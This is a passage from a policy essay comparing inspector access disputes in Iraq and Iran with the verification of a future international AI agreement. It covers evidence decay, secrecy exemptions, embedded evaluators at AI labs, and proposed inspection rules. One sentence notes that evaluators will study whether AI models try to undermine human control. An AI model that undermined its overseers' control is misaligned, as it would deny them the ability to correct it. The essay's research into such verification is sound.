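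| Kalaye Electric, 2003 | None known | Iran | Six months before sampling | No | Enriched uranium particles | Iran had tested centrifuges there |
| Parchin, 2012–15 | Conventional military site | Iran, despite a Council order | About 1,300 days | No | Empty, renovated building | Photographs said to show the explosives chamber |
| Varamin and Marivan, 2020 | Requests relied on foreign intelligence | Iran | Seven months | No | Man-made uranium | IAEA tied both to an undeclared programme |
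| Bombed facilities, from June 2025 | Fear of attack | Iran | Over 17 months by November 2026 | No | No entry | Not known |

Apart from the Sajud palace, these cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they overstate how often inspections failed. Even in the May 2025 report that led to the non-compliance finding, the IAEA said that Iran was still cooperating on routine safeguards, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog*. UNSCOM had said much the same about most of its inspections in 1997. In both countries, most of the trouble occurred at a few sites that inspectors had chosen out of suspicion.

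### Labels without limits

Iraq claimed an exemption for presidential sites without at first specifying which sites it meant. Its foreign minister, Mohammed Said al-Sahaf, said that inspectors should "avoid coming near" places that were part of Iraq's sovereignty and national security, and that UNSCOM had signed agreements to that effect. The Irish Times' *Iraq, US disagree on terms* reported this alongside a claim that 63 sites were off-limits. Iraq eventually named eight presidential sites. Without a list, it could wait to see where a convoy was heading and then declare the destination presidential. It stopped three teams on the road this way in the autumn of 1997. Butler protested that he could not accept a class of "sensitive-sensitive" sites, according to UNSCOM (1997).

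A fixed list of sensitive sites would have stopped Iraq from inventing new ones, but it would not have protected the evidence at the listed sites. Surveyors had mapped the eight presidential compounds by late March 1998, and inspectors still found most of the buildings empty. A state can also obstruct an inspection without claiming that a site is sensitive, as Iran did at Kalaye Electric by delaying the sampling.

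A self-judging exemption can do harm even if its boundaries are clear. Iran had accepted modified Code 3.1, a rule requiring it to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. It now says it has suspended the rule. The IAEA answers that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, neither side can change such arrangements alone. Iran has meanwhile announced new reactors without supplying their preliminary designs.

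But letting Iraq judge its own claims did less damage under the 1996 modalities. Iraq alone declared which sites were sensitive, but the label changed only how an inspection was supposed to proceed. In December 1998, Iraq declared two sites sensitive and then let the inspectors in without conditions. Letting a state judge its own claims is therefore tolerable if a false claim gains it very little, such as an escort or a covered machine, but much more dangerous if the claim keeps inspectors out.

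### Delay and the life of the evidence

A delay matters more the faster the host can remove or destroy the evidence. One measure of this is the length of the delay divided by the time the host needs to get rid of the evidence. If the ratio is well below one, most of the evidence should still be there. If it is above one, inspectors can conclude very little from finding nothing.

The lifetimes in this table are rough. Three hours is a guess for the papers in an office, and three days is about what Iraq needed at Abu Ghraib. Particles had survived for sixteen years at Varamin when inspectors sampled the site, so sixteen years is a minimum there.

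| Delay | Papers (3 hours) | Equipment (3 days) | Uranium particles (16 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes, Baghdad 1997 | 0.3 | 0.01 | Under 0.001 |
| 17 hours, Baghdad 1996 | 6 | 0.2 | Under 0.001 |
| 24 days, the 2015 nuclear deal | 192 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 1,300 days, Parchin | 10,400 | 433 | 0.2 |

Inspectors can still find uranium particles after a 24-day delay, but by then it is too late to find most equipment or any documents. At Marivan, uranium particles were still present after Iran had refused access for seven months, but the support buildings were gone by the end of the dispute.

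For documents, even a ratio of 0.3 is too high. Iraqis burned documents during the 50-minute wait of September 1997, and people with limited time presumably burn the most incriminating ones first. In March 1996, inspectors who entered a Baghdad building a day late reported that all the important documents were gone, according to the Washington Institute. In 1998 a brigadier failed, out of laziness, to hide the air force's list of chemical bombs, but inspectors can't rely on such exceptions.

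The delay also starts before the wait at the gate, when the host works out what the inspectors want. Freezing the site they are waiting to enter does not stop the host from removing things elsewhere. Charles Duelfer told a United Nations briefing in November 1997 that while Iraq held inspectors up at one place, vehicles would quickly converge on another and remove things.

In early November 1997, while UNSCOM's inspections were suspended, Iraq moved some of the machines that UNSCOM monitored. Al-Sahaf said Iraq did so because they "might be damaged by military strikes", the news agency Inter Press Service reported. According to a United Nations briefing, some of the equipment could make either aspirin or mustard gas, and workers could convert it quickly. By mid-December the machines were back at all the facilities that inspectors had checked. UNSCOM had found no evidence of misuse, except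 for one possible case at a chemical plant that it was still investigating. But the machines' return did not restore the continuous record of their use that UNSCOM had lost.

Uranium traces last longest, but how long depends on the clean-up. At Turquzabad, satellite images showed scraping and landscaping from early November 2018, which the IAEA (2021) considered consistent with sanitisation. Inspectors still found uranium particles there the following February. At Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had levelled, inspectors took samples within about a year of the clean-up but got nothing useful. Traces at other sites may therefore not last the 16 years they did at Varamin.

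Particles are also weak evidence of purpose. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan, and the IAEA stopped pressing Iran about the site. The IAEA did not change its view of the explosive tests there, but the particles could not show whether that view was correct.

Evidence from material accounts can improve with time instead of decaying. Between 1995 and 2000 Iran made uranium metal in experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories. According to its 2015 final assessment, the IAEA noticed in 2011 that several kilograms might be missing, but in 2014 it judged the gap to be within measurement error. In 2022 Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of uranium waste and metal from the laboratories, which gave inspectors a new measurement. By May 2024 the IAEA had told Iran that measurement error could not explain the shortfall. Iran disputes the calculation. If the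 IAEA is right, its evidence improved more than twenty years after the experiments, without anyone searching a suspect building.

### Special rules, small teams and closed rooms

Iraq used each special rule to argue for another. In 1992 it got one minister's office exempted, and in 1997 it wanted to close the "most secret rooms" of every security building. The report that Annan sent to the Council on the visits of March 1998 records Iraqi officials saying that the 1996 modalities were an agreement between the two sides and that the presidential sites were more sensitive still, so those sites needed special procedures of their own. It also records that UNSCOM accepted limits on satellite positioning equipment and Iraq accepted a flight over the Republican Palace, each on condition that this set no precedent. Dhanapala could not say whether any of these arrangements would apply to the next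 visit, so the next team would probably have had to negotiate them all again.

The arrangement at Parchin did not spread in this way. Iranian technicians took the samples there in 2015, but inspectors took their own at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin in 2020. Inspectors made those visits under the Additional Protocol, which already had rules for sampling. Special rules may spread more easily where the ordinary rules leave such details open, as UNSCOM's did.

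Limits on team size matter when inspectors have a lot to search and somebody inside can still move things. The four inspectors who entered an Iraqi site on 13 September 1997 could report signs that documents had been removed, but they could not trace the documents. Team size hardly mattered in other cases. The 1998 visits to the presidential sites involved 77 listed experts, who found almost nothing because Iraq had had months to prepare. One inspector found the air force document in a safe.

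Closing a room to inspectors is worse than limiting the size of their team, because the host can move whatever it wants to hide into that room. Iran's restriction at Kalaye Electric failed to hide the uranium because it was temporary and inspectors eventually sampled the workshop. A permanent exemption for some of the rooms might have kept the uranium hidden.

### Bargaining over access

When a state bargains over access, it can ask for things that have nothing to do with its secrets. In 1997 Butler wanted UNSCOM's planes to land at Rasheed, an airbase much closer to UNSCOM's Baghdad offices than the one it was using. The Council's resolutions already gave UNSCOM the right to use the airfield, but UNSCOM reported that Aziz said its planes could land there once he himself could fly from Rasheed to Amman.

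Iran has also treated some of its duties as voluntary. In a joint statement of March 2023, it agreed to let the IAEA carry out further checks "on a voluntary basis". The IAEA noted that Iran's obligations did not depend on the statement, but progress on it soon stalled. Technical talks planned for May 2024 did not take place because of unspecified "special circumstances". The Cairo agreement of September 2025 also included an existing duty, a report on the bombed facilities. On 7 November the IAEA reminded Iran that its safeguards agreement required the report too, according to the IAEA (2026). Iran ended the Cairo agreement 13 days later and still did not report. If inspectors put an existing duty into a new deal, the state can present the duty as a concession and withdraw it when the deal collapses.

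Still, bargaining sometimes works. The joint statement of August 2020 also called Iran's cooperation voluntary, but it got inspectors into Varamin and Marivan while the particles were still there. The IAEA might have waited much longer if it had insisted that Iran first admit that it was legally required to cooperate.

### Divided powers

Iraq had reason to think the Council would not act together. In October 1997, Resolution 1134 condemned Iraq's destruction of documents and called its conduct a flagrant violation. The Council's immediate response was to postpone the next sanctions review until April, as a delegate explained in the UN Security Council debate. Also in October, Iraq told UNSCOM's American staff to leave. When the United States prepared to bomb Iraq in February 1998, Russia and China opposed the strikes.

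Unity in the Security Council did not reliably bring access. All fifteen members voted for Resolution 1060 in June 1996, and Iraq turned inspectors away the next day. In late 2002 the members disagreed about who could authorise force, yet Iraq opened its palaces. Iraq probably cared less about the vote than about whether the United States was ready to invade.

### Differences between Iraq and Iran

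The UN Security Council had imposed inspection without limits on Iraq, a defeated state, so any exemption reduced the inspectors' existing rights. Iran negotiated its duties as a treaty party, and the terms it agreed to included some limits on inspectors. An Iranian refusal may therefore be lawful where an Iraqi one would not have been, though this did not excuse Iran's refusal of access to Parchin, which Resolution 1929 covered.

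Similar refusals also hid different things in the two countries. In October 1997 UNSCOM told the Security Council that with full access it would very probably find banned items, and that Iraq's obstruction tended to confirm this. Iraq was withholding some records, but the Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles. Iraq's obstruction had mainly protected Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. In Iran, obstruction hid evidence of a nuclear programme, including undeclared uranium that inspectors found once they gained access. These cases show what such rules allow a state to hide, but not how often states use them that way.

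The evidence of what was hidden is also much better for Iraq than for Iran. Investigators in Iraq could search the whole country and question its officials, while outsiders know about Iran's past nuclear work mainly from inspections, intelligence and one stolen archive. Some of Iran's refusals may have hidden either more or less than outsiders now believe.

### Whether enforcement decided the outcomes

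A sceptic could say that the wording of the rules hardly mattered, since Iraq's behaviour varied widely while the Council's demand for unrestricted access stayed the same. Iraq opened the presidential sites in 1998 only after the United States threatened to attack, and it readmitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion. Incentives can also work, as in 2015, when Iran stood to gain relief from sanctions and opened Parchin.

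The threat of force explains much of when inspectors got in, but the use of force kept them out. After the air strikes of December 1998, Iraq said UNSCOM's inspectors could not come back, Inter Press Service reported, and the country had no disarmament inspections for almost four years. A year after the attacks of June 2025, inspectors still could not check Iran's enriched uranium, the Washington Examiner reported in *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*. Threatening to bomb may get inspectors into a building, but bombing removes them and gives the state a better reason to keep them away.

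Enforcement also cannot explain what inspectors could do once a state had decided to admit them. In 2002 the threat of invasion alone did not end the special rules for Iraq's palaces. In Iran, inspectors visited undeclared places in 2019 and 2020, while the Additional Protocol applied, and have made no such visits since Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Relations with Iran were also getting worse, so the change in the rules was probably not the only cause. Pressure seems to have mattered more than the rules for whether inspectors got in. The rules had more effect on how long inspectors waited and what they could do inside, which often determined whether there was still anything to find.

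## Secrecy claims an AI agreement would face

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter a data centre or an AI laboratory, so no government has had to refuse them entry. But AI companies have begun admitting outside evaluators and specifying what they will withhold, and two European legal texts on AI already exclude military and security work. Inspectors under an AI agreement would probably hear similar secrecy claims.

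### Agreements in late 2026

In September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would still decide which incidents to report and how much to disclose about them.

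Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Compliance would be very difficult to check because the evidence would be inside military command systems. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would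 presumably include an international inspectorate.

Inside the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not limit the size of training runs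 or give foreign governments the right to check anything.

### What companies show their evaluators

Independent evaluators have gained more access to AI laboratories than any government's inspectors. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes, but it may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed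 and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This rule is useful because a company that makes a weak secrecy claim risks public criticism from evaluators who have seen the information.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's paper of 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Its access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would create security risks,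 expose intellectual property or be technically infeasible, but that it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to check when the information is both unfavourable and proprietary.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and cannot read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had chosen credible partners but had not kept its September promise.

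AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. OpenAI met part of this request. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators keep permanently inside large banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks a bank examiner's legal powers. Anthropic also chose the organisations its evaluators come from, and a foreign inspector at a classified site would meet much more suspicion. Anthropic said it needed evaluators because it could not publish everything about its safety work, some of which was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Inspectors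 enforcing a treaty limit on large training runs would have to ask for that information.

### Two security exclusions already in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly according to the harm they could do. Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes any system sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor gets the same exclusion as an army. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, wherever it runs. According to the preamble, a system with both military and civilian purposes remains within the Act.

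The Act does not name anyone to certify that a purpose is exclusively military. The company or ministry would decide first, a regulator could dispute its decision, and the courts would settle the dispute. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government does not escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The AI Act's exclusion is more explicit than the rules in that case, but judges could presumably still decide whether a purpose was exclusively military.

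The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in the same year. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. A later paragraph of the article excludes "matters relating to national defence" without conditions.

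The convention's phrase "related to" covers far more than the EU Act's "exclusively for". A system shared by a police force and an intelligence agency would probably stay within the EU Act, but a state could claim that it relates to national security and exclude it from the convention. The convention lacks the phrase that usually marks an exemption as self-judging, "which it considers necessary", so a state's claim could in principle be wrong, but no court is assigned to rule on it. States are supposed to settle disputes about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means, including a conference of the parties. Each government would therefore judge its own claim unless it agreed to let another party decide.

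There were good reasons for both exclusions. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from its work. The drafters were also writing rules to protect people from harmful uses of AI, and they had no arms limit to verify.

### What would follow from copying them

If an agreement banned training runs above a certain size unless the other parties had been told about them, but borrowed the EU's exclusion, a state could declare that its largest run was exclusively military. Nobody could easily prove otherwise during the run, because the same general-purpose model can plan an air raid and write software for a bank. The exclusion would no longer apply if a company later sold the model, but the run would already have finished.

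The borrowed wording would also make inspectors examine the purpose of a training run, when a limit on training concerns its size. A state might be willing to reveal the size. To test whether the purpose was exclusively military, inspectors would have to find out what the military wanted the model for, which is probably what it would be least willing to tell them.

The Council of Europe's wording would do more damage to an AI agreement. Any leading AI company's largest model has some connection to national security, if only because it could help people break into computers. A state could exempt the model's training run by involving its defence ministry, much as Iraq could have protected a file in 1997 by moving it to a ministry's headquarters.

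An agreement that copied the neighbouring provisions would cover even less. Article 2(8) of the EU Act excludes research and development before a product goes on sale, and Article 3 of the convention largely excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet. These rules make sense in a law about harmful products, but training happens before release, so an agreement with the same rules would exempt nearly every training run it was meant to limit.

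Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement handles military use more carefully. If Iran withdraws material for a permitted military purpose, the purpose stays secret, but Iran must still tell the IAEA the material's total quantity and composition.

Governments could reasonably reply that without any military exclusion, the states with the largest secret programmes might refuse to sign, and that an agreement without the United States or China would limit very little. How much an exclusion would weaken the agreement depends on how much it removes from inspection. Inspectors could still check the size of a training run if the exclusion hid only what a military model was for, but not if it kept them out of the building where the model was trained.

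### The secrets and the inspectors' questions

Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers train models on thousands of specialised chips, and the size of a training run is the total number of calculations the chips perform. This total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the share of that speed achieved, and the run's length in seconds.

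For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, do about 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The 40 per cent depends partly on the company's engineering secrets, but an inspector who did not know it could assume 100 per cent. At full speed, the chips could do at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in the month and would need 116 days to reach 10^26. Inspectors checking a limit of 10^26 could therefore clear a site with this many chips, for a single month, without learning anything about its algorithms. They would need to know the type of chip as well as the number, and to be sure that the run had not started earlier or partly taken place elsewhere.

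Other questions require more. This table compares the main secrets with what inspectors would want to know:

| Secret | Why the owner protects it | What inspectors would need | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy of the file has the model | Perhaps answers from the model, to match it to a declared run | Small |
| Algorithms and training methods | Rivals could build as good a model for less | Whether a prohibited kind of training took place | Small for a limit on size, large for a ban on a kind of training |
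| Military and intelligence workloads | They could reveal plans, targets and sources | Whether any of them was a large training run | Moderate |
| Chip counts | They show how much a state or company can do | The number and type of chips present | Almost complete |
| Data-centre vulnerabilities | They would help a hacker, saboteur or bomber | Power supply, cooling and network connections | Large |

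Weights are the easiest of these to protect. A thief could do great harm with them, but inspectors measuring a run don't need to take them away. The number of chips is the hardest to protect, because inspectors who come to count them will learn it even if the machines are covered. A state can ask only that few people be told the count. Iran's fear that inspectors' reports could help an attacker would apply here too. The chip count at an intelligence agency's data centre, together with the site's location and power lines, would interest anyone who wanted to bomb it.

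Inspectors would come into much sharper conflict with secrecy if an agreement banned a kind of training than if it limited the size of training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers and training rewards the better ones. Much of this work is running the model, so from outside it can look rather like ordinary use by customers. To study such training at OpenAI, Apollo is to receive code, datasets, results of training runs and the rewards. A company might show those to six people under contract, but a defence ministry would be much less willing to show them to a foreign official. Even a company's evaluators may be refused information, since intellectual property is one of OpenAI's grounds for withholding it.

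### How long AI evidence lasts

Computing leaves no physical trace as durable as the uranium particles at Varamin. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterward as one used to forecast the weather.

An operator can stop a training run within minutes and continue it later from a saved copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry that to another site in under half an hour. The files needed to resume training are several times larger, but they too could move within a day. Someone with control of the system can also delete or alter its logs. If inspectors had to wait as long as UNSCOM did in March 1996, the machines could be doing different work by the time they got in.

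The machines themselves are harder to remove. A standard Nvidia server of the H100 generation holds eight chips, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to about 10 kilowatts. The 10,000 chips in the example would fill 1,250 of these servers, weighing about 160 tonnes and drawing nearly 13 megawatts before cooling. Workers could probably remove them in days or weeks, but they would need lorries, which a satellite might photograph or an inspector at the gate might see. The transformers and cooling plant would take longer to dismantle.

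Inspectors have never tested any of this against a government trying to hide a run. The estimates below are based on how the equipment works and on what happened to papers and machinery in Iraq and Iran, so the last column matters as much as the others.

| Evidence | After a day | After a month | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run itself | Stopped or moved, if the operator wishes | The same | High |
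| Logs at the site | Possibly erased or altered | The same | High, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| Model weights | Probably still in existence, perhaps elsewhere | The same | High that copying is quick, low that inspectors would find them |
| Chips | Mostly still there | Possibly gone | Moderate |
| Power and cooling equipment | Still there | Almost certainly still there | High |
| Electricity bills and meter records | Still with the supplier | Still with the supplier | Moderate, lower if the site makes its own power |
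| Purchase and export records | Still with sellers and customs | The same | Moderate, because they are incomplete |
| What employees remember | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Low that they would speak freely |

Purchase records are useful because another country often holds some of them. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, for instance, so there should be a record of each licence. But Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, American records will cover less and less of China's capacity. An inspector who counted only the chips inside a state's borders would also miss any computing power it rented abroad. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

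Electricity records are better for exposing an undeclared site than for showing what happened at a declared one. If a building listed as a warehouse drew 13 megawatts for a month, its owner would have to explain why, since a warehouse should not need that much power. A declared data centre could use about as much electricity serving customers as training a model. After a month's delay, inspectors might still be able to work out the most computing the site could have done, but they would have little chance of establishing which of the two it was used for.

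A state could claim that a classified site's electricity bills were also secret, and it could order its own power company and chipmakers to withhold their records. Most of this evidence would survive a long dispute, but inspectors would need the state's permission to see it unless they could get it from a foreign seller or satellite images.

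## Access rules for classified AI sites

Governments have already agreed, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on detailed rules for inspecting secret military sites. Under Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which has been in force since 1997, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to "any facility or location" under the other state's control. The host may protect sensitive installations and confidential information only if they are unrelated to the convention.

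### How a challenge inspection works

To request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state names the site and explains its suspicion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection unless three-quarters of its Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can take part in that decision. At the IAEA, by contrast, a state that objects to a special inspection does not have to do anything until the Board votes.

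Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. This table assumes that the inspectors give the minimum 12 hours' notice and that the host uses all the time it is allowed.

| Hours after notice | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| 0 | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The inspectors land |
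| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the edge of the site and watch the exits themselves |
| 120 | The inspectors get inside |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Much of the time between landing and entry is for negotiating the *perimeter*, the boundary of the inspection. The host can propose a different boundary from the one requested, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. That boundary must include the whole requested area, so a dispute can delay inspectors for days but cannot put a building in that area off limits. At most declared plants, inspectors can be inside 27 hours after landing. The slower timetable applies to undeclared sites, where a cheating host would presumably put its weapons.

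Once at the site, inspectors can photograph traffic, take air and soil samples around the boundary and check departing vehicles, although the host may limit what they see. They cannot search people or private cars leaving the site. Staff can move things around inside, and the host may remove sensitive papers from offices to protect them. For the first 24 hours after the notice, nobody has to record what leaves. These gaps would matter more for AI than they do for chemical weapons, because a saved AI model, unlike a chemical production line, fits on a disk that someone could carry out in a pocket.

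Inside the site, inspectors get managed access on terms they negotiate with the host. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists. An AI agreement should copy that limit on analysis, because an instrument that can test for only one thing reveals very little else.

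Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that limits access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not "to conceal evasion of its obligations". The main weakness is that Part X gives no one the power to overrule the host on the spot. The inspectors can only record how much access they got, and the Executive Council reviews their report afterwards.

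No state has tested these rules. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, and there is no sign of a request since. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine and raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. It asked the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine and asked Sudan to complete a national investigation.

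The threat of inspection may be deterring violations, or governments may be afraid of accusing a rival and finding nothing. The record does not show which. Many members have also neglected to prepare for inspections. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter their country.

### What AI proposals say about secret sites

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the pessimistic assumptions that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to regulate even that. Any verification method must therefore be "compatible with secrecy and security". They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons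 even then.

Harack and colleagues' scheme would put devices used only for verification in data centres. It would also create a *mutually verified data centre*, checked and trusted by both sides, which could process a state's secret records and release only an answer, such as whether a training run had stayed within the limit. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This is good advice because inspectors cannot accidentally see a missile design in a building that holds only AI chips.

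Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the connections between chips
- sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A non-peer-reviewed working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, lists limits on military AI models among the rules that states might want to verify. Such limits might restrict the use of weapons data in training. To check such a restriction, inspectors would need a way to test the training data, which is among the most secret things at a military site.

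In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a lack of cooperation as a breach in itself, and that this lack of cooperation "could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation". Making refusal a breach is sensible, but presuming guilt is riskier because innocent states refuse too. Governments made much the same mistake with Iraq when they took its obstruction as evidence that it had banned weapons.

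The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Article V requires "all covered chip clusters" to be in declared facilities that inspectors can enter. The draft defines a cluster by its computing power, as anything above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so this wording covers a defence ministry's clusters as well as a company's.

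The draft suggests letting inspectors reach any cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. Members could also make challenge inspections. Inspectors could see the training data of monitored runs, with logging and other safeguards to stop them from disclosing classified material. Access to training data would show inspectors much more secret military information than they need to enforce a size limit.

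The draft seems weaker on who would settle a dispute. The council governing the agreement would start with two members, the United States and China. If China closed a site and the United States objected, only those two countries could decide the matter. If the council followed the chemical weapons rule, which bars both parties to a dispute from voting, it would have no eligible voters.

Work published in 2026 has mostly explained these ideas or compared them with older treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates a 2024 paper on tracking where chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the IAEA's methods one by one. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. The main 2025 studies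 are not fully independent of one another, because Aaron Scher helped write both the Oxford report and the MIRI draft, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the RAND paper.

### Rules for a dispute at the gate

Inspectors in Iraq and Iran lost much of their evidence while they argued about access. An AI agreement could answer the main failures there with eight rules:

1. Inspectors may enter any place, including military, intelligence and presidential sites.
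2. The host may protect only what is on a list fixed in advance: model weights, source code, the content of military and intelligence work, the names of staff, and security arrangements.
3. From the moment of the request, nobody may take chips or storage devices off the site, or delete logs or saved models.
4. Inspectors reach the chips within 24 hours. At declared sites, sealed instruments record all the time.
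5. A host that covers something must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question before the 24 hours run out.
6. A panel with no members from either side settles disputes within two hours.
7. Refusal is a breach, and a closed site counts as if it were running one training run at full capacity.
8. Inspectors report only the answers to agreed questions and may not give any government, including their own, anything else they learn.

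The list of protected information would be hard to negotiate, because every government would want to end it with "and other matters of national security". That phrase would let each government decide for itself what to withhold, which is the exemption Iraq claimed for its palaces. The number of chips should stay off the list, because inspectors need to know it.

The freeze must let the computers keep running, because a military data centre may be supporting operations, but nobody may delete anything. Keeping all the data would take up some of the host's storage space, a much smaller burden than a shutdown.

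A site could delete or alter its computer logs before inspectors entered, however short the deadline for entry, so the instruments have to be in place before any dispute begins. Each day they could send the inspectorate a *hash*, a short code calculated from that day's record. The hash does not reveal the record, but if anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the hash.

The panel would need a few technically trained people from countries that both sides accept, who may inspect the disputed item themselves. Britain could have shown its naval orders to the judges alone in the *Corfu Channel* case, and a ministry could likewise show a locked room only to the panel. If the panel cannot decide within two hours, the inspection should go ahead with the item covered.

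If a state closes a site to inspectors, the other parties could count its chips as running at full capacity without claiming that the state had trained a forbidden model. Suppose that the agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations and that a closed site has 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. By this count, the site would reach the limit after 29 days. The other parties could then suspend a benefit, such as chip sales, until inspectors got in. A state could still decide that secrecy was worth losing the benefit, but it would know the consequences beforehand.

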